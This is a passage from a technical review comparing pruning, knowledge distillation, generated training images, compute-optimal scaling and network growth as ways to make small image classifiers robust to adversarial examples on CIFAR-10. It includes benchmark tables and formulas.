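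Jian and colleagues also compared their pruned networks with narrower dense networks that had about as many weights and were adversarially trained for 100 epochs. At the highest pruning ratio, the pruned network led by 10.47 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.35 on CIFAR-100. But the CIFAR-10 result implies that the dense network, with about 2.9 million weights, reached only 33%. Zi and colleagues got 46.32% from a MobileNetV2 with fewer weights and plain adversarial training. The dense network, a narrow Wide ResNet, was probably poorly trained, and it had no teacher.

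Combining the two studies gives a better comparison. Both used a Wide ResNet-34-10 as parent or teacher, whose robust accuracy was 52.6% in one and 53.1% in the other. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The dense network is a ResNet-18 in the first row and a MobileNetV2 in the second.

| Non-zero weights | Dense, TRADES | Dense, RSLAD | Pruned, clean images only | Pruned, 20% adversarial images |
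|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–12 million | 49.23 | 51.49 | 49.03 | 51.07 |
| 2.3–2.9 million | 47.17 | 50.17 | 43.33 | 48.44 |

The distilled dense networks were the most robust at both sizes, and they also do much less arithmetic. Goldblum and colleagues count 13.3 billion multiply-and-add operations per image for the unpruned Wide ResNet, 1.1 billion for ResNet-18 and 0.19 billion for MobileNetV2. Even on hardware that skips every zero, the pruned networks would need three to four times as many operations as the dense ones.

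However, the pruned networks had about 88% clean accuracy, compared with 83% for the distilled ones, and could probably give up some of that accuracy for more robustness. The pruned networks also trained for half as many epochs, mostly on clean images. The comparison shows that distillation can compete with pruning at these sizes, but not that it is better in general.

### Generated images

Small networks have gained more from extra training images than from teachers. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but a generative model trained on them can produce millions more. The RobustBench figures that Lee and Chung accessed in February 2026 include a 2021 ResNet-18 with 12.6 million weights, trained on 100 million generated images. It reached 87.35% clean accuracy and 58.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy is 9.3 points higher than that of the ResNet-18 that Zi and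 colleagues trained with TRADES on the original images, and 5.8 points higher than that of Lee and Chung's best distilled student.

This ResNet-18 is also almost as robust as a 2019 Wide ResNet-28-10, a network three times its size that used extra real images and reached 59.53%. Networks with the larger architecture have since improved to 63.38% in 2021 with generated images and 67.73% in 2023. Training losses also changed over these years, so the improvement isn't due to the images alone.

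Producing the images requires a large generative network, but one set of images can train any number of small classifiers. Pruned networks can also use extra images, and HYDRA used half a million. Nobody seems to have compared pruned networks with small dense ones when both trained on 100 million extra images, so it's unclear how much of pruning's advantage would remain with that much data.

### The best size for a training budget

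With unlimited images, someone with a fixed amount of computation has to decide between a larger network and more training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured this trade-off by adversarially training eight Wide ResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They fitted the test loss with

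$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the images are. Training compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$. For a given amount of compute $C$, the best network size grows as $C^{0.48}$ and the best number of images as $C^{0.52}$, so ten times the compute calls for a network about three times as large.

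By this rule, the most robust earlier networks were too large for their training budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with 79 million weights using as much compute as an earlier network with 267 million. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

The fitted law also predicts the cost of training a network that is smaller than the best size. At the best size, the ratio of $A/N^\alpha$ to $B/D^\beta$ is $\beta/\alpha$, or about 0.92. If the network shrinks to a fraction $\omega$ of that size, keeping the same loss requires multiplying the number of images by

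$$\left(1-\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\left(\omega^{-\alpha}-1\right)\right)^{-1/\beta}$$

Bartoldson and colleagues report that halving the network's size requires about 10% more compute, which is consistent with an $\alpha$ of 0.18 to 0.20. The other rows in the table follow from that range.

| Network size, relative to the best | Images needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | about 2.2 times as many | about 1.1 times as much |
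| 1/4 | about 6 to 7 times | about 1.6 times |
| 1/10 | about 50 to 70 times | about 5 to 7 times |
| Less than about 1/40 to 1/60 | No number is enough | – |

Removing 90% of a network's weights leaves a tenth of its size. According to the law, a dense network of that size could match the *unpruned* network if it trained on enough images. Matching the pruned one should take fewer images, since pruning usually reduces robustness somewhat. But the last two rows extrapolate far beyond the experiments. A network with a tenth of 79 million weights is within the tested sizes, but training it on 50 times as many images would take billions. Most networks in the pruning comparisons are also smaller than the smallest in this study.

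Later scaling studies cover other kinds of robustness. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models against noise, masked image regions and other changes made without access to the model's gradients. Ten times the training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and ten times the model size by 13.4%. Size may therefore matter more for general robustness than Bartoldson and colleagues found under adversarial training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that larger text classifiers needed less adversarial training compute, relative to their pretraining compute, to reach a set level of robustness.

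### Growing a network during training

If a network needed extra capacity early in adversarial training, starting with too little should hurt. *GRAPE*, a 2026 study by Ye and colleagues, tests this by growing a network instead of pruning it. They started with a ResNet-18 whose eight blocks each had a quarter of their usual inner channels, then widened one block by about 15% at each step. A block reaches its full width after ten such steps.

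New channels start with random incoming weights but zero outgoing weights, so at first they don't change the network's answers. To decide which block to widen, the researchers took the singular values of its outputs on adversarial images and scaled them to add up to 1. They then calculated

$$u=\frac{1}{d}\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ are the scaled singular values and $d$ is the block's current inner width. The exponential estimates how many independent dimensions the outputs use. The block with the highest $u$ is doing the most with the least width, so it grows next.

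Most versions also had a stabilizing loss term based partly on adversarial weight perturbation. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. All the final networks need almost the same computation per image.

| Training | Weights, relative to ResNet-18 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 100% | 51.70 |
| Guided growth, no stabilizing term | 75% | 53.28 |
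| Stabilizing term, no growth | 100% | 56.05 |
| Stabilizing term, growth in a fixed order | 100% | 56.52 |
| Stabilizing term, guided growth | 79% | 56.94 |

Ye and colleagues compare the network grown in a fixed order with plain adversarial training and take the difference as evidence that the growth path matters. A fairer baseline is the stabilized network trained without growth. Stabilization adds 4.35 points, and growing the network to the same final shape adds only 0.47 more. Choosing which block to widen adds another 0.42, but it also changes the final layer widths. Nobody trained a network with those widths from scratch, so the widths alone could account for the extra 0.42.

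Guided growth added 1.6 points without the stabilizing term and 0.9 points with it, so the two methods may partly fix the same problem, such as robust overfitting. All the figures come from one architecture on CIFAR-10, with PGD as the only attack. The paper reports no repeated runs, so a gain of half a point could be chance.

Even so, the experiment is useful evidence that networks don't need extra capacity early in training. The growing networks began with about a quarter of the full network's weights and became at least as robust as networks that had all their weights from the start. This probably wouldn't hold for networks as small as those that collapsed on MNIST, because even the initial ResNet-18 has nearly 3 million weights.

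### How much of pruning's advantage could these methods replace?

In the 2019 experiments, pruning improved small dense networks by 0.4 to 4.9 points when the baseline trained successfully. Those baselines used plain adversarial training. Zi and colleagues found that switching a ResNet-18 from plain adversarial training to TRADES raised its robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.4 points, and that adding a teacher raised it by about two more. In other studies, a stabilizing term or generated images produced larger gains. For dense networks with a few million weights or more, these methods could therefore match pruning's usual advantage over plain adversarial training.

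But most of these methods could also improve a pruned network, so a fair comparison would give both networks the same teacher, images and stabilizing term. Pruning's advantage might then shrink, as the benefit of growth did in *GRAPE*, but no study has tested this.

There is the least evidence for these methods below a million weights, where pruning helped most. Distillation does not obviously prevent collapse, because a student can still learn to give the teacher's average answer for every image. Raising the perturbation budget gradually addresses collapse more directly. A teacher or more data might close the gap for slightly larger networks that train but lag behind, such as the ResNet with 44,000 weights that gained about 3.5 points from pruning in 2019. However, the smallest student in these distillation studies was about fifty times the size of that ResNet.
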